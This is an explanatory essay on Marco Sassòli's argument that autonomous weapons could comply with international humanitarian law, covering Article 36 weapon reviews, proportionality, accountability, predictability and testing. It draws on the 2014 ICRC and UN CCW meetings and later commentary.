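# Marco Sassòli on legal reviews of autonomous weapons and the questions of law still to be clarified

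## The duty to review new weapons and Sassòli's 2014 argument

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of war, limits whom and what the parties to an armed conflict may attack and which weapons they may use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for international armed conflicts, requires States to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful before adding it to their arsenals. Governments disagree about how well this legal review can deal with autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

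Marco Sassòli is professor of international law at the University of Geneva. In the podcast interview *Are lethal autonomous weapons compatible with the law of war?*, Gaeta and Spadaro introduce him as a renowned expert on international humanitarian law (IHL) and the author of a 2019 book on its rules and controversies. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), Sassòli argued that autonomous weapons could one day improve respect for IHL if engineers and States first met certain conditions.

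Whether such weapons already exist depends on the definition. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), uses a broad one. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after a person has activated it, sensor readings trigger the use of force by matching a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user does not choose the particular target or the moment of the strike. Mines meet this definition, and so do some of the close-in systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Sassòli had a more capable machine in mind, one that learns or adapts to changing circumstances and engages targets in an open, unstructured environment. He wrote that no weapon could do this in 2014, though he reported agreement that one could be developed within twenty years. His claims about advantages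 apply to that future machine, not to mines.

### Three rules on attacks

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier who surrenders or lies wounded is no longer a lawful target. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. According to the ICRC, an autonomous weapon that reacts to the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one that reacts to the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over may well strike civilians fleeing in similar trucks.

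Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose an army wants to destroy a radar station that guides the enemy's air defences and stands beside an occupied apartment block. The commander must estimate the civilian deaths and damage and weigh them against how much destroying the radar would help the operation. If the rest of the air defences have already collapsed, the strike gains much less, and the same number of civilian deaths may be excessive.

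Precautions in attack are duties of care. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. If a missile has been launched at a military truck and a bus full of civilians pulls up beside it, an operator who can still divert the missile must do so. In the ICRC's view, a commander may have to decide against using an autonomous weapon that strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, if another available weapon would let a person intervene and reduce the harm.

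Commanders apply these rules in the field, to a particular target at a particular time. Under Article 36, officials make part of the assessment earlier, sometimes years earlier, with only a design, test results and a plan for the weapon's use.

### How an Article 36 review works

Article 36 covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of new weapons and other new means or methods of warfare. It requires the State party to determine whether the Protocol, or any other international rule that binds it, would prohibit their use "in some or all circumstances". Means of warfare are the tools, and methods are the ways of using them. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, points out that Article 36 is one of the few rules of IHL that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

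The treaty duty falls on the States that have joined the Protocol. In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, which the ICRC published to help States set up their procedures, Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006) write that the duty arguably reaches every State. They reason that no State may use unlawful weapons, so a State that takes this seriously has to find out whether its new weapons are unlawful. Some practice outside the Protocol fits this argument. The United States, which is not a party, conducts reviews, and it and Sweden set up formal mechanisms in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, gave the American date as 1947 in a report that the ICRC excerpts in its online casebook. This appears to be a mistake, since Lawand and colleagues cite a Department of Defense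 instruction of 16 October 1974.

Few States had set up review mechanisms by the time of the guide. Lawand and colleagues listed six that had given the ICRC the instruments establishing them: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. France and the United Kingdom told the ICRC that they carried out reviews under defence ministry instructions, but did not make these available.

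The words "study, development, acquisition or adoption" cover the whole life of a weapons programme. Under the ICRC guide, a State that builds its own weapons reviews the concept, then the prototypes and their tests, and finishes before it signs the production contract. A State that buys a weapon reviews it before the purchase, and may not rely on the manufacturer's opinion or on another State's review. "New" means new to the State concerned, so an old missile counts when an army first acquires it. A modification that alters a weapon's function calls for another review, as does a new treaty that may affect the weapon's legality.

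The line between research and "study" is less clear. According to the ICRC's report of a 2014 expert meeting, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), one speaker suggested that open-ended research needs no review but that research for a specific weapon programme does. Starting the review early also has a practical benefit, because a State that waits may spend years and a great deal of money on a weapon it cannot lawfully use.

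The reviewer then compares the weapon with the law in a fixed order:

1. The reviewer looks for a specific ban or restriction, in a treaty that binds the State or in customary law, the unwritten law that arises from the general practice of States. Poison, blinding lasers and expanding bullets all fail here.
2. If no specific rule applies, the reviewer turns to the general rules on all weapons. These prohibit weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, weapons expected to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, and weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. Proportionality belongs to this step too.
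3. Where neither treaties nor custom settle the matter, the ICRC guide recommends considering the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The phrase comes from the Martens clause, a provision that dates from the Hague Convention of 1899.

The third step is controversial. The ICRC recorded that some participants at the 2014 expert meeting thought States had to test new weapons against the Martens clause. Others read the clause only as a reminder that general international law still applies where no treaty covers a technology.

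To make the comparison, the reviewer needs to know the law and also the types of target the designers had in mind, the accuracy and failure rate of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon covers, and the injuries it causes. For most weapons, doctors, engineers and soldiers can supply these facts. They are harder to establish for autonomous systems because States have no standard method for testing such systems.

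Under the words "in some or all circumstances", a reviewer may find a weapon unlawful in every use or only in certain situations. A poisoned weapon is always unlawful, while a weapon with a very wide destructive radius may be lawful against a column of tanks in a desert but unlawful against a single command post in a town. The reviewer must consider the weapon together with its normal or expected use, but need not foresee every possible misuse, since almost any weapon can be misused. If the weapon would be unlawful only in certain situations, the reviewing authority can approve it with conditions. According to the ICRC guide, those conditions belong in the rules of engagement or the operating procedures, where the troops who use the weapon will find them. A reviewer might, for instance, approve an autonomous system for use against missiles on the open sea and forbid its use in a crowded harbour.

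The State that wants the weapon conducts the review itself. Article 36 lets each government decide the form of the procedure, and most States with a known mechanism have placed it under the defence ministry, which also orders the weapons. Other parties to the Protocol may ask how the procedure works, because Article 84 requires States to share it, but they have no right to the findings, and the reviewing State need not publish them. Heyns, in the report excerpted by the ICRC, called the process "one of internal introspection, not external inspection" and noted that it rests on good faith. Outsiders can therefore seldom tell whether a State reviewed a weapon rigorously, which is one source of the dispute over whether reviews are enough.

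### Sassòli's conditional

Sassòli published his article in *International Law Studies*, a journal of the US Naval War College. He argued that autonomous weapons may have advantages if certain demanding conditions hold, but he did not claim that they would make war more lawful.

The first concerns the machine, which must be able to perceive the information that compliance with IHL requires and then apply the law to it. In a summary of his talk to the Red Cross meeting, printed in the ICRC's report, Sassòli called perception the main challenge. Even a system perfectly programmed with the rule on surrender could not apply it if it could not detect that a man was raising his hands.

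People must also be able to guarantee that the machine will not do anything its makers did not want. Sassòli's legal reason was that IHL addresses human beings, not machines, so humans must remain responsible for what the weapon does. In his view, they can do so only if it is always possible to predict its conduct. Much of his argument depends on this requirement, and tests may not be able to show that software that learns meets it.

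His remaining condition is that states agree how to read certain rules when a machine carries out an attack within limits that people have set. The issues Sassòli named are the accountability of producers and programmers, the supply of up-to-date information about military advantage, the standard for comparing machines with human beings, and the meaning of "feasible" precautions. His argument also depends on the legal premise that targeting decisions do not involve subjective value judgements that a machine could not make. If that premise is wrong, the argument fails even with better sensors and software.

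Sassòli told the Red Cross meeting that, until there was evidence of revolutionary technical progress, it might be wise to confine autonomous weapons to use against declared hostile forces in high-intensity conflict, in situations that need no proportionality assessment. According to the ICRC's text of his summary, even then the weapons would first have to be able to sense who was surrendering or otherwise out of the fight.

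Sassòli based his hope for autonomous weapons partly on experience. In armed conflicts he had come across many violations by human beings and none by robots, though he admitted that no robots were there to commit any. He wrote that only human beings can deliberately choose to break the rules they have been told to follow. A robot does not hate, fear, get hungry or tired, or have an instinct to survive. Soldiers often kill to avoid being killed, whereas a robot can hold its fire until the last moment, when the target's status is clear. It can also take in more information at once and process it faster. He also thought it more reasonable to expect compliance from an engineer in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier on a battlefield.

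The argument is stronger against violations that soldiers commit out of panic, exhaustion or revenge than against those that commanders order. Sassòli had said that robots do not commit rape. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), the political scientist Heather Roff replied at the UN meeting of May 2014 that rape is often State policy. Belarus warned at the same meeting that a government could program weapons to kill every adult in an enemy population. Such weapons would carry out that program more reliably than an army of conscripts, who might disobey. Sassòli addressed this danger by arguing that a State which uses a weapon programmed in peacetime to ignore IHL fails in its duty of precaution as soon as a conflict starts, which makes the conduct unlawful but no less likely.

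According to the ICRC, several participants in the Red Cross meeting also objected that many of the supposed advantages are available from remotely operated weapons under direct human control. A drone operator is not in danger either, and can also wait. This objection narrows Sassòli's case but does not refute it, since a remote operator can still be tired, vengeful or overwhelmed by information.

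### The two meetings of 2014

Sassòli presented these views to governments twice in spring 2014. One occasion was the ICRC's expert meeting in Geneva from 26 to 28 March. Government experts attended from 21 States, including China, France, India, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with 13 independent experts, including roboticists, lawyers and ethicists. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may report what people said but not who said it. The ICRC report therefore attributes most remarks to "one speaker" or "a participant", and only the signed summaries, including Sassòli's, show what a named expert argued.

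The second meeting took place at the United Nations in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired it. On the opening day the ICRC presented the highlights of its March discussion (*Autonomous weapons*, 2014). Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban. Her detailed account lists 86 governments as attending, 74 of them parties or signatories to the convention and 12 observers, while her overview gives 87. UN agencies, the ICRC and non-governmental organisations also attended. The meeting was informal, with a mandate to discuss questions but no power to adopt rules.

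Sassòli spoke on the second afternoon, in the session on IHL, alongside Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University. According to Wareham, he told the delegates that computers might one day distinguish civilians from combatants as well as soldiers do, and he called predictability imperative but conceded that every weapon can malfunction. Pakistan's delegation remarked that the panelists all thought autonomous weapons were not inherently illegal. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied the next day that other legal experts disagreed, and that new law would be the best solution.

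## The legal questions Sassòli wants settled

On the last day of the UN meeting, Acheson (2014) wrote in *Meaningful deliberation* that all three legal panelists had treated existing international law as sufficient and had expected autonomous weapons to comply with it better than existing weapons used by soldiers. Acheson objected that neither point was certain and that both relied largely on assumptions about future technology.

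Sassòli himself called his technical premises assumptions, and his case depended on further agreement among States. In the ICRC's printed summary of his talk, he raised six main questions and answered some more fully than others.

### Programming in peacetime

Most of IHL applies only once an armed conflict has begun. Years before that, an engineer may write the software that determines which vehicles a weapon attacks, and may have retired by the time anyone uses the weapon. If IHL did not cover this work, it would not govern some of the decisions that matter most to the people under attack.

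Sassòli suggested that IHL applies to all conduct of a State that aims to have effects during an armed conflict. To those who think the law applies only later, he could answer that the duty of precaution binds the State as soon as the conflict starts. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) has taken the compatible position that decisions during development must ensure that people can use the weapon lawfully in its intended circumstances.

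The suggestion works less well for software that was not written for war. Heyns told the Red Cross meeting that each programmer normally develops one aspect of a program, which may also serve non-military purposes. An engineer who writes image-recognition software for crop surveys is not aiming at effects in an armed conflict. Sassòli's test would still apply to the State that later builds the software into a weapon.

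Sassòli called criminal responsibility "trickier" without elaborating. One likely reason is that a war crime must be linked to an armed conflict, and there may be no such conflict when a programmer does the work in peacetime.

In the summary, Sassòli mentions Article 36 only when he raises the question of peacetime conduct. He mentions it in a parenthesis because it already applies in peacetime, and he wanted to know how far the rest of IHL does. The abstract of his article does not mention Article 36. His answers still matter to reviewers, who cannot compare a weapon with a rule until they know what the rule requires when a machine carries out the attack.

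### Whom the law binds

The main duties of precaution in Additional Protocol I fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When a weapon selects its own target, it is unclear who decided on the attack. Some lawyers wonder whether the phrase requires a human to plan and decide.

Sassòli holds that IHL addresses only human beings, but that the people who plan and decide upon an attack may be far from it in time and place. They must define the parameters within which the robot attacks and make sure that it complies with them and has the information it needs to apply them. On this view, an officer who sends a weapon to attack one type of armoured vehicle in one valley until dusk has decided upon the attacks that follow.

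The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) instead sets out an "IHL requirement for context-specific human assessments". The officer in the example might satisfy both views, because the officer considered a particular valley on a particular day. A programmer who fixed the same parameters ten years earlier, for any valley in any war, would not have assessed a specific context. Sassòli's summary sets no limit on how far in advance people may fix the parameters, although his later points about military advantage imply one.

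Heyns went further than the ICRC, writing that most legal and moral codes assume that humans will make decisions to kill. Bobillier, then a master's student in Geneva, included the passage in a teaching case she prepared under Sassòli's supervision. Heyns cited the Hague Convention's requirement that combatants have a person in command, and the Martens clause with its principle of humanity. The Hague rule is weak support, because a commander who sets a weapon's parameters is arguably still in command of it. The Martens clause may be stronger, but lawyers disagree about whether it imposes any duty of its own.

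If the law binds only humans, some human has to answer for an unlawful attack. In his abstract, Sassòli lists the accountability of producers and programmers first among the issues to clarify. Heyns devoted his talk at the Red Cross meeting to the obstacles to accountability. A commander could say that superiors had authorised the weapon and that other people understood the technology better. Criminal liability requires a guilty state of mind, and Heyns doubted that courts could expect a commander to "foresee the unforeseeable". Manufacturers might be liable for a defective product, but this is largely untested for such weapons. States are responsible under international law, but not criminally, and they have not often paid compensation for violations of IHL.

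Heyns saw one advantage in the machine recording its every move, since this would give investigators better evidence. He still concluded that using the weapons without clear accountability would be unlawful. In the United Nations (2013) report, which he wrote as Special Rapporteur, he had warned that an adequate system of accountability might be impossible to devise.

Sassòli guards against this gap by requiring that people can always predict what the weapon will do, because a commander who knows this cannot blame the machine afterwards. If the prediction fails, most of Heyns's objections apply again.

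### Whether targeting requires subjective judgement

Sassòli bases his premise that targeting needs no subjective value judgements on his reading of the law. He thinks targeting depends on an objective assessment of facts, such as whether a building is a barracks and how many people live next door.

Sassòli acknowledged that several authors and military manuals describe targeting decisions as subjective. He asked whether they meant that commanders do decide this way, which he called an "unfortunate reality", or that they ought to. For proportionality, he wanted an agreed formula, with indicators of what should and should not count, for human operators as much as for machines. He hoped that the needs of programmers would lead to the clarification of rules that had stayed vague. He conceded that manufacturers might find it impossible to model the infinite variety of possible situations.

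Peter Asaro of The New School in New York took the opposite view at the UN meeting. According to Wareham, he argued that human judgement is built into the Geneva Conventions and that the laws of war rest on recognising the humanity of those about to die. He said a machine cannot reason morally or consider the value of a life. If Asaro is right, even a weapon that always reached the same result as a careful commander would fall short, because nobody would have considered the lives at stake.

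At the Red Cross meeting, Asaro made a moral argument that does not depend on how one reads the Conventions. He wrote that the law may permit a soldier to kill an enemy combatant, but this does not show that the soldier should kill a particular combatant at a particular moment. He asked whether a weapon might pass an Article 36 review, conform to IHL in some uses, and still cause serious problems once many armies had adopted it. He thought the best option was to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons. Sassòli could accept much of this argument without changing his answer, because he was asking what the law already requires.

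The legal disagreement is sharpest over the word "excessive". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, told the UN meeting that there is no quantitative way to balance military advantage against civilian lives. A formula would have to set how many expected deaths a given advantage can justify, and someone would have to choose that number, because no sensor can supply it. Sassòli's formula would therefore move the value judgement from the commander to the States that agreed on it. This might be an improvement, since the same standard would apply to everyone and outsiders could criticise it, but it depends on an agreement that States have not reached.

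Sassòli could still be right that the test is objective, because a court can find without a formula that no reasonable commander would have ordered an attack. But that kind of objectivity is of little use to a programmer, who has to turn the test into instructions.

### Military advantage when plans change

The philosopher Maciek Zając divides proportionality judgements into three components, the first of which is estimating collateral damage. Sassòli thought a machine might one day do this. He could imagine a robot that sensed the necessary information about civilians and even evaluated the risk to them, if States adopted objective formulas.

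He considered military advantage the harder problem. The advantage of destroying a target changes constantly with the commander's plans and both sides' operations, most of which can't be observed from the weapon's location. Even a perfectly programmed machine would need constant updates, unless the attack would have no effect on civilians or a clearly negligible one. According to the abstract of his article, the machine also needs these updates to determine whether something is a military objective. Sassòli called this need for updates the most serious IHL argument against weapons that stay fully autonomous over considerable periods.

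In Wareham's account of the UN meeting, Sassòli said almost the reverse, that autonomous weapons would be better able to evaluate military advantage. Sassòli's signed summary and the abstract agree, and they are better evidence of his view than another person's notes.

The following example is not Sassòli's. At six in the morning, a commander sends an autonomous aircraft to destroy a bridge that an enemy armoured brigade is due to cross at noon to join a battle. The commander expects the strike to kill five civilians in the houses beside the bridge, and reasonably judges that these deaths are not excessive compared with the large advantage of keeping the brigade out of the battle.

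At nine the commander's superiors call off the battle and move the army north, so the brigade no longer matters to their plans. A few supply trucks may still use the bridge, so destroying it would bring a small military advantage, and the bridge remains a military objective. The expected harm is still five deaths, which is now excessive compared with the advantage of delaying a few trucks. The attack was lawful at six, but it would now be disproportionate, so the commander must cancel it. If the trucks stopped coming too, the bridge might no longer be a military objective, and the rule of distinction would also forbid the attack.

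The aircraft's cameras show the same bridge and the same houses throughout. Israel suggested at the UN meeting that designers could program a weapon to wait for human input when the situation is unclear. This would not help here, because nothing in the images is unclear. The aircraft needs a message from headquarters, and if the enemy jams the link, it will attack based on a plan that no longer exists. A short time limit on the mission would reduce the risk by leaving less time for plans to change.

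### Limiting use for the time being

This problem helps explain Sassòli's interim advice to use autonomous weapons only against declared hostile forces in high-intensity conflict, where no proportionality assessment is needed. If no civilians are at risk, there is nothing to weigh against the military advantage, and a change of plan cannot make the attack disproportionate. He guessed that use in counterinsurgency, where fighters live among civilians, would take longer. At the UN meeting, the United Kingdom made a similar suggestion about places without civilians, but added that this would require a high level of human oversight.

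The advice removes the need to weigh civilian harm, but Sassòli acknowledged that the weapon must still recognise soldiers it may not attack. The ICRC (2026) considers compliance especially difficult in attacks on people, because their status and protection can change rapidly before a strike. Even in an empty desert, it would be hard for a weapon to recognise that a tank crew climbing out with its hands up is surrendering. An attack on an unoccupied radar station would raise fewer such problems, but Sassòli defined his limit in terms of hostile forces rather than objects.

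It may also be hard to keep the weapons within the limit. Some participants at the Red Cross meeting doubted that armies would use them only in simple, predictable settings. Heyns pointed to drones, which States had readily used outside armed conflicts while relying on the more permissive rules of IHL.

### The average soldier as a standard

Sassòli compares an autonomous weapon with an average soldier. He allows a "consolidated assessment" of its advantages and disadvantages, which suggests that faster processing could make up for weaknesses elsewhere. But he requires this assessment for every attack. A weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers in open country and more in towns may have the better record over a whole war, but it must still decline an attack in a town and signal that a human being should carry it out.

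This rules out the common argument that autonomous weapons are acceptable if they save lives on average. It also makes an Article 36 review harder, because the reviewer examines a type of weapon before any attack takes place. The reviewer can at most check whether the weapon recognises attacks it should not carry out. States would first have to settle the parameters of the comparison, and Sassòli proposes none in his summary.

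Heyns agreed that a weapon that performs worse than humans should not be used. He thought it would have to perform at least slightly better, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to minimise civilian casualties. In practice he expected a much higher standard. He argued that the law already holds medical specialists, and apparently technology in general, to higher standards, and that people would be outraged when machines killed civilians. He also argued that automated killing threatens human dignity and so needs very good reasons.

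The prediction of outrage does not establish a legal duty. A higher standard could also lead to more deaths if it ruled out a weapon that was somewhat better than the soldiers who would fight in its place. Heyns's appeal to Article 57 is harder to answer, because matching the average soldier is not enough if a remotely operated weapon is available and would cause less harm.

### Feasible precautions and the duty to interrupt

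Sassòli asks what is feasible for the people who use an autonomous weapon. They might send a reconnaissance drone first, wait for nightfall or choose a different weapon. If only the machine's options counted, people using a crude weapon would have lighter duties than people using a good one, because a weapon with a poor camera can verify very little.

Autonomy can also add to their duties, since Sassòli notes that it may make some precautions feasible that would not be feasible for a soldier. For example, a robot could check a house by watching it for an hour without risking anyone's life, which a patrol under fire could not do. He also wrote that States must take measures to stop an enemy from tampering with the system and turning it against them or their civilians.

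Sassòli found the duty to interrupt an unlawful attack "particularly tricky". He argues that designers must make the weapon as good as a human at perceiving changes in its environment. That was a demanding condition in 2014, when a speaker on civilian robotics told the Red Cross meeting that robots had little ability to perceive their surroundings and adapted poorly to unexpected changes. The United States told the UN meeting that a weapon able to deactivate itself at the last moment might reduce injury where a human operator had lost communication.

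Such a weapon could stop an attack when a bus pulls up beside a military truck, but not in the bridge case, because there the change happens at headquarters. To meet the duty in both cases, the weapon needs good perception and a way to learn that the plan has changed. Sassòli requires both in separate places in his summary, but he does not explain there what the weapon should do if the updates stop arriving.

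### Sassòli's later statements

In a podcast on 1 September 2021, Gaeta and Spadaro interviewed Sassòli about the rules that constrain autonomous weapons, and they referred listeners to the 2014 article in their notes. Sassòli gave a fuller statement in the second edition of his textbook, *International Humanitarian Law* (2024), which added a discussion of meaningful human control, a proposed standard for human involvement in the use of force whose content is disputed. He explained his thinking in a Lieber Institute post about the new edition, *New Challenges and Old Problems for International Humanitarian Law* (2024).

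Sassòli saw a broad consensus that armies may use these weapons only under meaningful human control, but he feared that the consensus was a façade. A person who only confirms a computer's suggestions may become an alibi, because the machine processes data far faster than a human can and people tend to trust its output too readily. He doubted that States would soon accept a meaningful operational definition of such control.

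Sassòli's own definition draws on the work of Jonathan Kwik and has three parts. The user must be sufficiently aware of what the system can do, what risks it carries and how it will interact with its surroundings, and someone must study its behaviour after each use. A human must take the final decision to use the weapon for a given mission. A human must also set its internal parameters and restrict where and for how long it operates. Strength in one part can compensate for weakness in another. Sassòli thought the three parts together would make someone accountable, because a person would be mentally involved in the attack and would have caused its result.

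Sassòli called the question of whether humans must also be able to intervene during an operation "most controversial." If they must, the weapon needs to have a permanent communication link, produce explanations of its actions, and shut down its lethal functions when the link fails. He left open the possibility of doing without intervention if people exercise stronger control in the other ways. He was skeptical of a purely passive veto because people who only have to watch pay less attention.

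The post does not withdraw any of his answers from 2014. He still allows people to set the parameters in advance, and he does not return to the question of subjective judgement. But he now puts more emphasis on what people must know and do than on what the machine must be able to perceive and calculate. The alternative without human intervention must also be consistent with his earlier view that a weapon needs constant updates on military advantage. The two are compatible if the mission is short or civilians are not at risk. If a weapon searches for targets over a populated area for days, his 2014 argument still requires a working link to the commander.

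## Whether an autonomous weapon can be predictable enough to review

Sassòli requires that people can always predict what an autonomous weapon does. This depends on a technical assumption. In the summary of his talk that the ICRC printed, he allowed for weapons that learn, but assumed that their creators can at least limit their autonomy enough to prevent unwanted conduct.

Keeping a weapon within limits is easier than predicting everything it does. Suppose engineers build an aircraft that cannot release its missiles outside a certain stretch of open sea. Its users cannot predict which warship it will attack, but they know that it will not attack a town. A literal duty to predict every action would rule out all autonomous weapons, because their users never choose the particular target or the moment of the strike. Sassòli probably did not mean this, since he was defending such weapons. British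 speakers at the Red Cross meeting similarly expected the overall activity of an autonomous system to be predictable, even if its individual actions were not.

### Three meanings of "predictable"

An engineer may call software predictable if the same input always produces the same output (determinism). A tester may call a weapon predictable if its error rate is known, and a commander may call it predictable if he or she can foresee its effects in a particular place on a particular day.

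A deterministic weapon can still be unpredictable. Heyns told the Red Cross meeting that autonomous weapons would be unpredictable "not because computers act randomly" but because nobody can foresee every interaction between a system and complex surroundings. A deterministic program that misidentifies a certain kind of tractor as an armoured vehicle will do so every time, and its makers may not find out until the weapon encounters one. Weapons also don't have to be deterministic to be predictable enough to review. Artillery shells scatter at random around the aiming point, but gunners know how widely they scatter and can keep them away from a village.

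A known error rate is more useful, but it is an average, so a commander who knows only that a weapon errs in 1 per cent of its engagements cannot tell whether most of those errors happen in streets like the one ahead.

Sassòli's argument requires the weapon's effects to be foreseeable, because people are responsible for particular attacks. They must know enough about the weapon and the setting to judge whether the attack will be lawful, though they need not be certain of the outcome. The ICRC takes much the same view in its position paper of October 2025, which it reissued in March 2026 with an executive summary. The ICRC considers an attack with an autonomous weapon indiscriminate if the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain the weapon's effects, and compares such an attack to firing blind.

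### The exchange at the United Nations

At the UN meeting of May 2014, Sassòli said that predictability is imperative and that every weapon can malfunction. These remarks are consistent if he meant that a weapon's effects must be foreseeable, rather than that it must never fail. A commander can allow for a known risk of malfunction, just as a gunner allows for the chance that a shell falls short.

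According to Wareham, France asked Sassòli what "predictable" meant and how predictable autonomous weapons were. France had said the day before that autonomy implies unpredictable actions. On that definition, a weapon that met Sassòli's condition would not be autonomous. One speaker at the Red Cross meeting had similarly distinguished automatic systems, which follow fixed rules, from autonomous ones, which reason with probabilities and so introduce uncertainty. Israel, however, told the UN meeting that autonomous weapons might comply better with the law because they would be more predictable and unemotional. A machine may well be more consistent than a frightened soldier, but its behaviour can still have unforeseen effects.

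In its statement on the opening day, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked how anyone could adequately test a weapon and verify its performance "without predictability in its likely effects", and it raised the problem again after the legal panel had spoken. The problem is partly circular. A test shows what a weapon did on one occasion. To conclude anything about its next use, testers must assume that it will behave the same way in similar conditions, which is part of what they wanted to find out.

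At the Red Cross meeting, an unnamed speaker argued that a weapon would be unlawful unless someone could guarantee its compliance with IHL in all circumstances. No testing could support that guarantee for any weapon, autonomous or not. The ICRC's position paper uses the more achievable standard of normal or expected use.

### Testing in 2014 and since

Participants at the Red Cross meeting in March 2014 had already heard that no standard methods existed for testing autonomous systems. One speaker suggested simulations but acknowledged that verifying complex software was very difficult. Another said it was already possible to build a weapon that selected and attacked targets fully autonomously, if the user accepted a high rate of failures and accidents.

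Darren Ansell of the University of Central Lancashire explained where the errors came from. A robot first classifies what its sensors detect, for example as a blue car with 90 per cent certainty. It then combines many such classifications into a picture of the situation, generates plans and selects one. Each step adds to the uncertainty. Ansell said the techniques that performed best at these tasks were often unpredictable, and some used random processes. Regulators had no way to certify them for flight control or weapons release. All the safety-critical software then used in aircraft was deterministic.

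Much of this is now out of date. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2014, and the ICRC reports that armed forces are rapidly integrating artificial intelligence into targeting and developing swarms. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Libyan government had attacked convoys with Kargu-2 drones, which needed no data link to their operators. Copeland calls this the first recorded use of an autonomous weapon in armed conflict in *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, though mines would count as earlier examples under the ICRC's definition.

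Determinism also matters less than Ansell's account suggested. Engineers can train a neural network, fix its parameters and run it so that the same image always gets the same label. The network is then deterministic, but people can't predict from this how it will label an image unlike those in its training data. Buchan notes that developers cannot always explain why such networks behave as they do.

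Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found that legal reviews still had no standard methods or protocols. Reviewers used to deal mainly with hardware performance and with software that stayed the same once an army had the weapon. Systems that learn require far more testing and data, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II*.

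### What a clean test record proves

The figures in this example are an illustration and do not describe a real weapon. Testers run 300 independent trials in which a weapon could wrongly attack a civilian vehicle, and it never does. If the chance of a wrongful attack in each trial is *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

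(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent.

The true rate may be much lower, but the tests do not show that it is. If it were 1 per cent, an army could expect about ten wrongful attacks in 1,000 such encounters. To lower the bound to 0.1 per cent, the testers need ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995 trials without a mistake. If the weapon makes one mistake, they need about 4,700 trials in total.

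The trials must also be independent. Replaying the same recording 300 times through deterministic software gives the same result each time, so it counts as one trial. A bound for all the trials together is also weak evidence about any one kind of situation. If only ten of the 300 trials involved a crew trying to surrender, and none of those ten produced a wrongful attack, the upper bound on the rate of wrongful attacks on surrendering crews is still about 26 per cent.

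The inference fails if the battlefield differs from the test range in ways that matter. Suppose the weapon wrongly attacks one in five tractors and makes no other mistakes. On the range, one vehicle in 1,000 is a tractor, so the overall error rate is 0.02 per cent and the weapon has a 94 per cent chance of passing 300 trials without a mistake. The army then sends it to a farming district at harvest time, where half the vehicles are tractors. The error rate is now 10 per cent, ten times the bound the tests seemed to establish. More trials on the range would have helped little, because its mixture of vehicles was so different from the district's.

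With an explanation of how the software works, the testers could learn whether the weapon responds to a gun barrel or merely to large wheels. This is a good reason for the ICRC to ask that people be able to explain a weapon's output as well as predict it.

In war, an enemy also changes the conditions on purpose. In the Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series*, US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario from a symposium in May 2025, in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks and the other side's sensors no longer recognised them as military objectives. That mistake would spare a lawful target, but deception could also cause a weapon to attack civilians. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime, partly because of such countermeasures.

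The 3,000 trials tested one version of the software. After an update, the results remain good evidence only if someone can show that the update did not affect the behaviour in question.

### Reviewing a type and judging an attack

Reviewers of a weapon type cannot make the comparison Sassòli wants for every attack. They can only test whether the weapon recognises the attacks it should leave to a human.

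A designer could, for example, program the weapon to hold its fire whenever its confidence in a classification falls below 99 per cent. This works only if about 99 in 100 of the objects classified with 99 per cent confidence are classified correctly. Testers can check this in the conditions they have tried. In unfamiliar conditions, the software may be just as confident in a wrong classification, and those are the cases in which Sassòli most needs the weapon to hand over to a person.

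Existing reviews may not examine this part of the weapon. Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force explains in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) that reviews do not normally extend to distinction, proportionality and precautions in specific attacks. Reviewers assess whether the weapon can be used lawfully and leave its use to commanders. The ICRC's 2006 guide is somewhat broader, since it includes proportionality among the matters reviewers should consider. The usual division of labour makes sense for a rifle, because the soldier who fires it applies the targeting rules. If software selects the target, however, the commander relies on functions that the reviewer did not assess.

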